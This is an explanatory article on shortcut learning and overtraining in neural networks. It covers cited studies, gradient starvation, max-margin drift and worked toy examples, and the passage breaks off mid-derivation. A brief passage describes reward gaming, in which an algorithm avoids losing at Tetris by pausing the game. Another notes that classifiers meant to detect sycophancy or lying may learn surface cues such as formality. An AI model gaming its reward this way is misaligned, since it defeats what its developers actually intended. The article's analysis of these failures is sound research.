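# Shortcut learning and overtraining: when further training makes a model rely more on surface patterns

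## What is a shortcut, and what counts as overtraining?

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model relies on a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone trains an image classifier on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The classifier then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it reduced its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

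The background is the *shortcut*. The animal's shape, which determines the right answer, is the *core feature*. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 training photographs show the animal against its usual background. These are the *majority examples*, in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The other 50, cows on sand and camels on grass, are the *minority examples*. A rule based only on the background gets 95% of the photographs right but every minority example wrong, so its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

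*Reliance* is how much a model's output changes when the shortcut changes and the core feature stays the same. If moving a cow from a meadow to sand in a photo lowers the model's probability for "cow" from 0.95 to 0.30, the model relies heavily on the background. A *conflict test* measures reliance across many examples in which the shortcut and the core feature point to different answers. A model that classifies by background scores near zero on this test, while one that classifies by the animal's shape scores about as well as it does on ordinary examples.

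In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but never "cow". They also trained a classifier on wildlife pictures from ten fixed cameras. It misidentified 19% of the animals in new pictures from those cameras and 41% in pictures from other places in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%, so the error rate still more than doubled in new places with most of the background removed. Lighting and camera angle also differ between sites, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the background.

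Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, isolated the effect by changing only the shortcut. Their classifier had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 (labelled −1, say) from 5 to 9 (labelled +1). To each digit they attached an extra number, +*B* or −*B*, as a stand-in for the colour of the background. In training, this number had the same sign as the label with a probability they could set from 0.5 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). The test was a pure conflict test, in which the signs always disagreed. The stronger the relation in training, the worse a linear classifier did on the test, although the digits alone were enough to separate the two classes. So a weak core feature cannot fully explain reliance on a shortcut.

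Researchers can also score reliance itself. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) probed trained models with 900 artificial inputs that evenly covered the combinations of a shortcut feature and a core feature. They measured how closely the model's decisions followed the shortcut alone and subtracted how closely they followed the core feature alone, which gives a score from −1 (all core) to +1 (all shortcut). They then subtracted the score of the statistically best classifier, because when neither feature predicts the label perfectly, some use of the shortcut may give the most accurate predictions the data allow.

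The name "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many scattered failures of neural networks were one problem. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to its questioners' body language.

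### Loss, steps and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training adjusts them to lower the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. For a classifier, the loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. This is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.11 for 0.9 and 0.01 for 0.99. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it even after the model gets every training example right.

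*Standard training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the *n* training examples:

*L*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*_i), *y*_i)

Here θ stands for the parameters, *f*_θ(*x*_i) for the model's output on example *i*, *y*_i for the right answer and ℓ for the loss on that example. Because the loss is averaged over all examples, a shortcut that works well on the majority lowers it a lot. With 950 majority and 50 minority examples, the majority has nineteen times the weight in the average.

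Training proceeds in steps. At each one the program takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction the loss falls fastest, and moves the parameters a little that way:

θ ← θ − η ∇*L*(θ)

The factor η, the *learning rate*, sets the size of the move. An *epoch* is one pass through all the training examples. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training. In a typical small run, Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) trained language models on 5,400 examples of computer code in batches of 128, so one epoch took 43 steps. They saved a checkpoint every five steps.

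*Early stopping* means ending the run, or choosing a checkpoint, before the training loss reaches its minimum. The best checkpoint depends on the test data. Beery and colleagues kept two models from each run, one picked for its accuracy at the familiar cameras and one for its accuracy at a camera outside the training set.

Language models go through this process at least twice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes *pretraining*, in which a model starts from random parameters and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. This may take months for large commercial models. *Fine-tuning* continues from the pretrained parameters on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as questions with good answers, and typically takes minutes to hours. Many developers then add *reinforcement learning*, in which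 the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Why held-out data miss a shortcut

The textbook failure of training is *overfitting*, in which a model fits accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new examples. Developers detect it by splitting the data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Both parts are *in-distribution*, meaning they come from the same source.

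A shortcut still works on held-out data from the same collection. If 95% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, then about 95% of the held-out cows do too, and a rule that identifies cows by the grass scores about as well on them as it did in training. The rule fails on *out-of-distribution* data, which come from a different source.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitted rules, which work on the training data but fail on held-out data from the same source, from shortcuts, which work on both but fail on systematically different data. Only some decision rules work on all three. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of this sort easily, but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear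 in the other corners, because it had learned their positions. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the better answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", so whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what someone wants to use it for.

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) show that held-out accuracy can completely miss a network's reliance on a shortcut. They stacked two small images on top of each other. The bottom half, a coat or a dress, was the core feature, and the top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the label. The network scored 99.95% on held-out images of the same kind, but only 50.75%, which is chance, when the top half was blanked out. Then they replaced the digits with photographs of aeroplanes and cars, which are harder to tell apart than coats and dresses.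 The network trained on these images scored 99.12% on held-out data and 98.95% with the top half blank, so it had hardly used the shortcut. The two networks' held-out scores differ by less than one percentage point, so those scores alone don't show that the first network relied on the shortcut far more than the second.

Murali and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. That may not hold in every case, but their result is a good reason to distinguish the shortcut, which is a property of the data, from the trained model's reliance on it.

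Adding more data, the usual cure for overfitting, does not reliably remove shortcuts either. More data from the same source reduce the effect of chance patterns in any one sample, but they also include more pictures of cows on grass. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets contain systematic biases. They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. More scans from the original hospitals would have shown the same tokens.

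### Three things called overtraining

Overtraining generally means training a model past the point that serves the goal. Researchers use the word for at least three different events, depending on the goal, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

One kind of overtraining is continuing to train a model after it has learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein use the term this way. In one of their runs, a model had picked up 93% of the target skill by step 8 of 40, and the broad harmful behaviour that worried them appeared only afterwards. Showing this kind of overtraining requires a curve of task performance, to find where learning levels off, and a second curve for whatever is expected to go wrong later.

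Another is *pretraining past the most compute-efficient length*. A developer with a fixed computing budget can spend it on a larger model or on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models to find the best division (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022), and concluded that the amount of text should double whenever model size doubles. Their work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. In the notation of *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a model is overtrained when its token-to-parameter ratio *M* exceeds the compute-optimal ratio *M*\*.

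By that standard, nearly every small model in use is deliberately overtrained. The rule would give a model with 8 billion parameters 160 billion training tokens, but Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi et al., 2026) reports a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for standard models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. Developers accept the inefficient training because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that overtraining is the efficient choice when the compute budget must also cover generating many answers per question. Calling a model overtrained therefore doesn't imply that it has got worse or stopped improving. If the extra training makes a model harder to fine-tune, that is called *catastrophic overtraining*.

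The remaining kind is *optimising a proxy reward too far*. A *proxy reward* is a measurable score used during training as a substitute for the developers' actual goal. Both may improve up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while progress toward the goal stalls or reverses. Geirhos and colleagues count exploiting such a score as a shortcut, and mention an algorithm that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. In the cow example, the labels were correct and the rule failed only when the scenery changed. Pausing Tetris was a failure from the start, in the same setting where the algorithm trained, but the score did not reflect this. Evidence for this kind of overtraining therefore has to include a second measure of the goal, one that training did not optimise.

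### A shortcut that grows, one that persists, and a loss of ability

Several things could explain why a model does badly on unusual cases after long training. Its reliance on a shortcut may have grown during training, which would be a reason to stop sooner. Or it may have relied on the shortcut from early on, and further training did not remove that reliance. In that case, stopping sooner would not help, and the data or the training method has to change. The model may also have become worse in general, with no shortcut involved.

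We can distinguish these histories by testing successive checkpoints on the same animals against their usual backgrounds and against swapped ones. A single test of the finished model is not enough. The figures below are invented to illustrate each history.

| What happened | Usual backgrounds, early → late | Swapped backgrounds, early → late | Gap, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut grew | 95% → 97% | 85% → 60% | 10 → 37 points |
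| The shortcut persisted | 95% → 96% | 60% → 61% | 35 → 35 points |
| General loss of ability | 95% → 83% | 91% → 79% | 4 → 4 points |

Accuracy on the swapped pictures falls both when the model relies more on the shortcut and when its general ability declines, so its column alone can't show which happened. The gap between the two tests separates these cases, but only roughly, because a model can lose ability and rely more on the background in the same run, and a model that has declined to guessing shows no gap. Scores need to be tracked alongside accuracy, because they often grow more extreme as training continues, and a swapped background can then shift them further without changing any decisions.

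The term "out-of-distribution" can be confusing here because *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses it for standard benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and common sense, meaning tasks other than the one the model was fine-tuned on. A drop on those benchmarks shows that the model has lost some general ability. It doesn't show whether the model relies on a shortcut, because the benchmarks don't set a pattern from the fine-tuning data against a core feature. To test for a shortcut, researchers have to identify the suspected one and change it while keeping the right answer the same.

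## Why do networks learn the easy pattern first?

The direction of each training step comes from the *gradient*, which averages the contributions of all the examples in the batch. The network therefore learns a pattern quickly when most examples contribute large parameter changes in the same direction.

A classifier with only two inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Let *s* stand for the background and *c* for the animal's shape, each positive when it suggests "cow" and negative when it suggests "camel". The classifier's score is *w*_s·*s* + *w*_c·*c*, and both weights start at zero. One photograph then pushes a weight by

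(1 − *p*) × *y* × (the input that the weight multiplies)

Here *y* is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and *p* is the probability the model currently assigns to the right answer. At the start of training, *p* is 0.5 for every photograph.

In the earlier example of 950 majority and 50 minority photographs, if both inputs have size 1, the average push is 0.5 on the shape's weight and 0.45 on the background's, because the minority photographs push the background's weight the other way. The classifier therefore doesn't learn the background first just because it is common. But a background fills most of the picture, so its input can be larger. If that input has size 3, the average push on its weight is 1.35, and the weight then multiplies an input of size 3. The same step changes the score by about 4.05 through the background and 0.5 through the shape, so the classifier learns the background about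 eight times as fast.

In real images, shape is also harder to learn than background color. A classifier can detect green scenery by adding up pixel values, but no fixed sum of pixel values can identify a cow. Until the network's early layers respond to edges and outlines, the shapes of different cows push its weights in different directions, and these updates largely cancel out.

Researchers call the preference for the simplest adequate pattern *simplicity bias*, and it can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predicted the label equally well. They ranked the features by how many straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while scrambling all the harder ones left it perfect. Adding more of the harder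 features didn't change this.

### Gradient starvation

As the classifier learns the background, *p* rises on the majority photographs, so the factor (1 − *p*) shrinks and weakens their push, including their push towards the shape. A classifier that uses only the background reaches its lowest loss when it gives the right answer a probability of 95% on majority photographs and 5% on minority ones. The factors (1 − *p*) then add up to 950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95, down from 500 at the start, so the push towards the shape has fallen to 19% of its original strength.

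In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) analyze a network in which one part has fully learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs roughly zero. They derive that, with a share λ of minority examples, the gradient for learning the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the shortcut. This factor is about 4% when 1% of the examples are minority examples, and it falls to zero when there are none, so the network stops learning the core feature.

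Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They solved the training equations for a small network under strong assumptions, including that each class consists of one repeated input. The time the network needed to reach a given confidence was inversely proportional to the input's size and frequency, so an input twice as large and three times as common takes about a sixth of the time.

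Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020), one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained model's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their parameters.

They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used the horizontal coordinate almost alone, and the boundary ran very close to the data. Training longer didn't restore the curved boundary, nor did several standard remedies for overfitting, but a penalty on large scores, which weakens the coupling between the features, did.

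Gradient starvation is not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature also predicts the label in the test data.

### A linear shortcut against an XOR rule

The most complete analysis so far is by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the batch-by-batch training described earlier. Each input in their analysis is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The core feature is an *exclusive-or* (XOR) rule, under which the label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. Neither number alone carries any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

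The network has one layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Training draws fresh examples at every step, so the network can't memorise any.

Training begins with a very short stage in which each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. After that the two reinforce each other. The shortcut weight *w* changes in each step by about

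η(|*w*| + θ)

where η is the learning rate and θ the size of the initial weights. Each gain is proportional to what is already there, so growth is exponential. The XOR component grows at a similar rate, but its extra push at the start is smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*, which is 100 for inputs of 10,000 numbers. Nothing suppresses the XOR rule at this stage. The shortcut simply has a large head start, and soon the network's answer matches the third number on nearly every input.

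The second phase takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have a positive margin of about γ, and the minority examples a negative one of about −γ. The shortcut weight changes by about

η*w*(1 − λ − ψ(γ))

where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ) is the probability the network gives the right answer on majority examples. As this probability approaches 1, the shortcut grows more and more slowly. Meanwhile the growth of the XOR component shrinks in proportion to e^−γ, which is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

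The outcome depends on the share of minority examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the correlation maximally strong when that share falls towards zero faster than 1/log *d* as the input length *d* grows. In this case, they prove that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. The network trains for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, so the failure isn't due to too little training.

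With a constant share of minority examples, the shortcut weight stops growing, by the formula, when ψ(γ) = 1 − λ. At that point, the few badly misclassified minority examples reduce the weight as much as the many well-classified majority examples increase it. If training goes past this point, the weight starts to shrink and the network can begin to learn the XOR rule. In simulations with inputs of 100 numbers and a large enough minority share, several neurons learned the rule around step 500.

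LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for the constant case, but they solve a simplified version with one neuron. There the core feature, XOR, grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority share. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are in the minority and 0.09 when 1% are, so a tenfold cut in the minority share slows growth more than fourfold. The core feature still overtakes the shortcut eventually in this model, which suggests that for any fixed minority share, starvation may delay the core feature rather than block it permanently.

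### Overlapping phases and shifting preferences

Several methods for repairing a biased model assume that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, which may not be true of every network. These methods stop training a first model early, treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority examples, and give those more weight in a second round of training.

Qiu and colleagues found that the two phases don't always separate. They trained networks on two kinds of artificial rule. One kind, a *parity* rule, multiplies several inputs of +1 or −1 together, and if any one is left out, the rest give no information about the answer. At the start of training, each additional input in the product weakens the gradient by a factor of roughly √*n*, where *n* is the total number of inputs. When the shortcut used four inputs and the core rule used ten, the network learned the shortcut in an early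 spike and the core rule much later.

A *staircase* rule adds up products of increasing length, so learning the short ones helps with the longer ones. Here the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, and the repair methods failed. The examples they picked out overlapped poorly with the real minority, and upweighting those examples didn't improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircases resemble real data more closely, because real features also build on simpler ones. They also note that popular benchmarks often have unusually easy shortcuts, which would make a clean separation look more general than it is.

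Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core rule slowed the learning of that rule. When the correlation was strong, the network kept the shortcut after it had learned the core rule. Some neurons specialised in the shortcut and others in the core rule, a split that LaBonte and Muthukumar also saw in their simulations.

In Qiu and colleagues' loss formula, the shortcut stays useful even when the core rule already contributes to the score. Suppose 10% of the examples are minority examples. If the core rule contributes nothing, the loss is lowest when the shortcut contributes about 2.2. If the core rule contributes 2, the best shortcut contribution falls only to about 1.3, because the shortcut still adds confidence on the other 90% of examples.

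A model's preference can also shift without any hidden neurons. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) derived how a linear classifier trains with squared-error loss on two clusters of points, where cluster membership was the shortcut. The classifier aligns with the shortcut on a timescale of 1/(η(*v* + Δ)) and with the true rule on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate, *v* measures the distance between the clusters and Δ measures the spread within them. In their example *v* was 16 and Δ was 0.1, so the classifier learned the shortcut about 160 times sooner. The shortcut classified 90% of the examples correctly, but the classifier later abandoned it almost completely.

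In a second setting, two groups of data followed slightly different rules. The classifier did better at first on the group with the larger spread, but by the end of training it could do better on the other group if that group was common enough. A single checkpoint can therefore be misleading about which group the finished model will do better on.

Jain and colleagues saw related shifts in deeper networks on image data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports the same order for coloured handwritten digits, where the network learns the colour quickly at first and the digit's shape becomes dominant only later.

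### What decides which feature wins

A measure of how easy a feature is to learn shouldn't depend on already knowing which feature the network came to rely on. Murali and colleagues used *prediction depth*. At each layer of a network, they classified an input by the labels of its nearest neighbours in that layer. The input's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this classification stops changing.

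In the stacked images, the handwritten digits had an average depth of 2.2, the coats and dresses 3.9, and the aeroplanes and cars 6.8. This order matches the earlier result that the network used a digit in place of the clothing but did not use a photograph that way. The order of depths was less decisive when both features were very easy. With a white patch of depth 1.1 as the shortcut and digits as the core feature, accuracy without the patch averaged 69% and varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

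How hard a pattern is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a patch whose position reveals the answer. An ordinary network can easily learn to use that position, but a network designed to ignore position can't.

Hermann and colleagues separate two properties that the word "easy" tends to blur. *Predictivity* is how often a feature gives the right answer, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They made a core feature 90% predictive and a shortcut feature 85% predictive, but made the shortcut 64 times as large in the input. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers were biased towards the shortcut, and deeper ones more so. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour was less predictive.

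Linear models showed little of this bias when compared with the statistically best classifier. But they can still rely on shortcuts, since the linear digit classifier of Nagarajan and colleagues failed its conflict test.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe availability in terms of the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), a table showing, for every pair of examples, how much a training step on one changes the model's output on the other. The table can be broken down into independent patterns, each learned at a speed set by a number called its *eigenvalue*. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks as e^(−η × eigenvalue × time), where η is the learning rate, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue is learned in a tenth of the time.

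Lim and colleagues prove that, for linear networks and clustered data, patterns tied to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. The majority examples form the large clusters, so the network first learns the shortcut those examples share. The researchers also broke down the outputs of small image networks in the same way. There, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues corresponded mainly to the backgrounds of bird photographs and to artificial patches in the corners of digit images.

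The shortcut also keeps more influence after training has converged, because the examples within each cluster vary. For example, two clusters might hold 95% and 5% of the data, with centres at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin. If the variance within them is 0.5, Lim and colleagues' formula gives them final weights of about 0.66 and 0.09. If the variance is zero, both get a weight of 1 and the imbalance has no lasting effect.

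The size and consistency of the first gradients seem to explain why networks learn the shortcut before the core feature, while starvation helps to explain why the core feature then takes so long. Lim and colleagues show that the shortcut can still dominate when training uses Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large scores. They also find early shortcuts with a squared-error loss, as do Jain and colleagues, so early learning doesn't depend on the particular way the usual classification loss flattens out.

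In a 2026 study of text classifiers, researchers tried to put the competing features on one scale. They used 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and lying or truthful. For each pair of features, they fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on data in which the two features agreed perfectly. For example, the model might learn to tell Spanish code from English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it had followed. There were 663 usable pairs and two ways of combining the values in each, which made 1,326 contests.

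Each feature received a "strength", similar to an Elo rating in chess, and the difference between two strengths predicts how decisively one feature dominates the other. When the researchers left out a pair and predicted its result from the remaining pairs, they identified the dominant feature 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for simple linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

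Language and "leetspeak" (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features, and both are visible throughout a passage. Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. If every sycophantic reply in a training set is also formal, a classifier meant to detect sycophancy may well detect formality instead. Harmfulness was a stronger feature in a model with 27 billion parameters. Naming the intended feature in the prompt often helped the fine-tuned classifiers but did little for the linear ones.

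AI tools ran most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The main author worried most about the automatically written passages. The author put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The main contests also contained no minority examples, so nothing in the data favoured the intended feature. These contests measured finished classifiers, so they can't show which feature each one learned first.

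### Generative classifiers as a test

If starvation keeps networks from learning core features, a training objective that a shortcut can't satisfy should help. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input, and the background may be enough to predict the label. A *generative classifier* learns how probable the whole input is given each label, then picks the label that makes the input most probable. Learning to model the background isn't enough to model the animal, so the classifier can still learn from every example.

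In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained models of both types from scratch and compared them on five benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three of the benchmarks, accuracy at a new hospital for the tissue slides, and accuracy on the worst region in a later period for the satellite images.

| Task | Standard training | Generative classifier |
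|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair in portraits | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Toxic online comments | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 35.8% |

They also measured the gradients on the toxic comments. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient on majority examples quickly vanished, while the gradient on minority examples started high but eventually decayed. In the generative classifier, the two gradients stayed similar and rose slightly during training. Gradient starvation predicts this pattern, although a generative model's gradient never falls to zero on single examples anyway.

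Larger ordinary image classifiers did no better, so model size doesn't explain the generative classifiers' advantage. Learning to model text doesn't explain it either. Li and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model to predict both the comment and its label, but without using the label to predict the comment. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for a model trained to predict only the label and 61.4% for the generative classifier.

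The gains came with a drop in average accuracy on the toxic comments, from 90.6% to 79.8%. In an artificial dataset with a much noisier core feature, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and minority examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the method favours features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the core feature is one of them.

That artificial dataset also shows that fading gradients can't be the whole explanation. The generative method computes its answer directly from averages and variances, without gradient descent. When the core feature was cleaner, it still relied far less on the shortcut than ordinary logistic regression did, so part of its advantage must come from which solution its objective favours.

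### Why early learning does not explain later growth

Large early gradients explain why a model learns a shortcut first, and starvation explains why it may learn the core feature late or not at all. Neither explains why the model would rely more on the shortcut once it already classifies its training examples correctly. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the shortcut grows more slowly as the majority's margin rises, and it can shrink when the minority is a constant share of the data.

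Their network also trained on fresh examples at every step, as did the networks in Qiu and colleagues' main experiments and Jain and colleagues' theory. A developer who trains for many epochs shows the model the same few minority examples repeatedly. The model can then memorise those 50 photographs without learning what a cow looks like, and keep using the background for everything else.

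## Why can a shortcut grow after the training data are already fitted?

A classifier that gets every training example right still has a loss above zero, so training goes on changing it. Under the usual classification loss, often called the *logistic loss*, each example contributes

log(1 + e^−*m*)

where *m* is the example's *margin*, the label times the model's score, and log is the natural logarithm. A positive margin means a right answer. The loss is 0.049 at a margin of 3, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.000006 at 12. If a linear classifier has a positive margin on every example, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing a single decision. The weights therefore keep growing for as long as training continues.

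In the two-input classifier of cow photographs, the decisions depend only on the ratio between the two weights. Doubling both weights doubles the effects of the background and the animal's shape on the score, so the classifier doesn't rely more on the background relative to the shape. In general, the decisions depend only on the *direction* of the list of weights. A shortcut can come to dominate the decisions late in training only if this direction keeps changing after the classifier fits the data.

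### The drift towards the max-margin classifier

The direction does keep changing, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where it ends up. Suppose that some linear classifier gets every training example right. The *max-margin classifier* is then the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Soudry and colleagues proved that after *t* steps of gradient descent the weights are

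**w**(*t*) = **ŵ** log *t* + **ρ**(*t*)

where **ŵ** is the max-margin classifier and **ρ**(*t*) is a remainder, which stays bounded for almost every dataset. As log *t* grows, the remainder matters less and less, so the direction approaches that of **ŵ**. The starting weights make no difference to the destination, and neither does the learning rate if it is small enough.

An example with a large margin *m* contributes roughly e^−*m* to the gradient that updates the weights. If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, the one with the smaller margin contributes about 150 times as much. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20, and it contributes about 22,000 times as much. Before long, practically all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the decision boundary, the *support vectors*, which determine the max-margin classifier.

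The weights turn toward the max-margin direction very slowly. After *t* training steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/*t*, but the distance to that direction has fallen only in proportion to 1/log *t*. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a growing norm combined with a slow rotation.

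Researchers usually consider the drift a good thing. When a dataset has more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions fit it, and many of them do badly on new data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard error bounds for large-margin classifiers can account for why gradient descent finds a direction that does well. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, although it had made almost no training errors since epoch 400. Its held-out loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 over the same period, because growing weights made it more confident about the images it still got wrong. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop.

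But those bounds apply to data from the same source as the training data, and the held-out images come from that source too. A large margin on photographs of cows in meadows does not guarantee that the model will recognize cows on sand.

### An example in which the shortcut grows

In an invented example, 60% of the training photographs show the animal small in the frame, against its usual background. The other 40% are close-ups that show the animal's shape very clearly, against an unusual background. The shape is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. Both values are multiplied by the label, so a positive number favours the right answer. The majority examples have a core value of 1 and a shortcut value of 2, and the minority examples have a core value of 10 and a shortcut value of −2.

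Training starts from zero weights. The first update points along the average example:

0.6 × (1, 2) + 0.4 × (10, −2) = (4.6, 0.4)

With a learning rate of 1, the weights become half of that, 2.3 for the core feature and 0.2 for the shortcut, because the factor (1 − *p*) starts at 0.5. The majority examples now have a margin of 2.3 + 0.4 = 2.7 and the minority examples have a margin of 23 − 0.4 = 22.6, so a single step fits the whole training set. The classifier also passes a conflict test. It gives a new photograph of a small animal against the wrong background, (1, −2), a score of 2.3 − 0.4 = 1.9, or an 87% probability of the right answer.

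At a margin of 22.6, the minority examples contribute almost nothing to the weight updates. The majority examples contribute the rest, which points along (1, 2), so the shortcut's weight now grows twice as fast as the core feature's.

| Steps | Training loss | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Probability of the right answer on the conflict photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 87% |
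| 113 | 0.002 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000002 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 0.4% |

Accuracy on the training data is 100% in every row, and it would also be 100% on held-out photographs of the same two kinds. The max-margin classifier here has a core weight of 0.2 and a shortcut weight of 0.4. It gives the majority examples a margin of exactly 1 and the minority examples a margin of 1.2, but it gets the conflict photograph wrong, with a score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. After a million training steps, the ratio of shortcut weight to core weight has reached only about 1.07, compared with 2 for the max-margin classifier, so further training would keep making the classifier worse on the conflict test.

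The timing depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the first step gives the core feature a much smaller lead, and the decision on the conflict photograph flips at the sixth step. At both learning rates, the classifier has fitted all the training data by the time the decision flips.

### An example in which more training helps

The result reverses when the core feature is equally clear in every example, as in a dataset that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse. The core feature, again multiplied by the label, is always 1. The shortcut, likewise multiplied, is +1 in a share *p* of the examples and −1 in the rest. The max-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, because a core weight of 1 already gives every example a margin of 1, and any weight on the shortcut would lower the margin of the minority.

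To get exact formulas, Nagarajan and colleagues use the exponential loss e^−*m*, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, and let training move in infinitely small steps, with *t* as the training time. For *p* = 0.9 the two margins are

majority: *w*_c + *w*_s = log(1 + 1.8*t*)

minority: *w*_c − *w*_s = log(1 + 0.2*t*)

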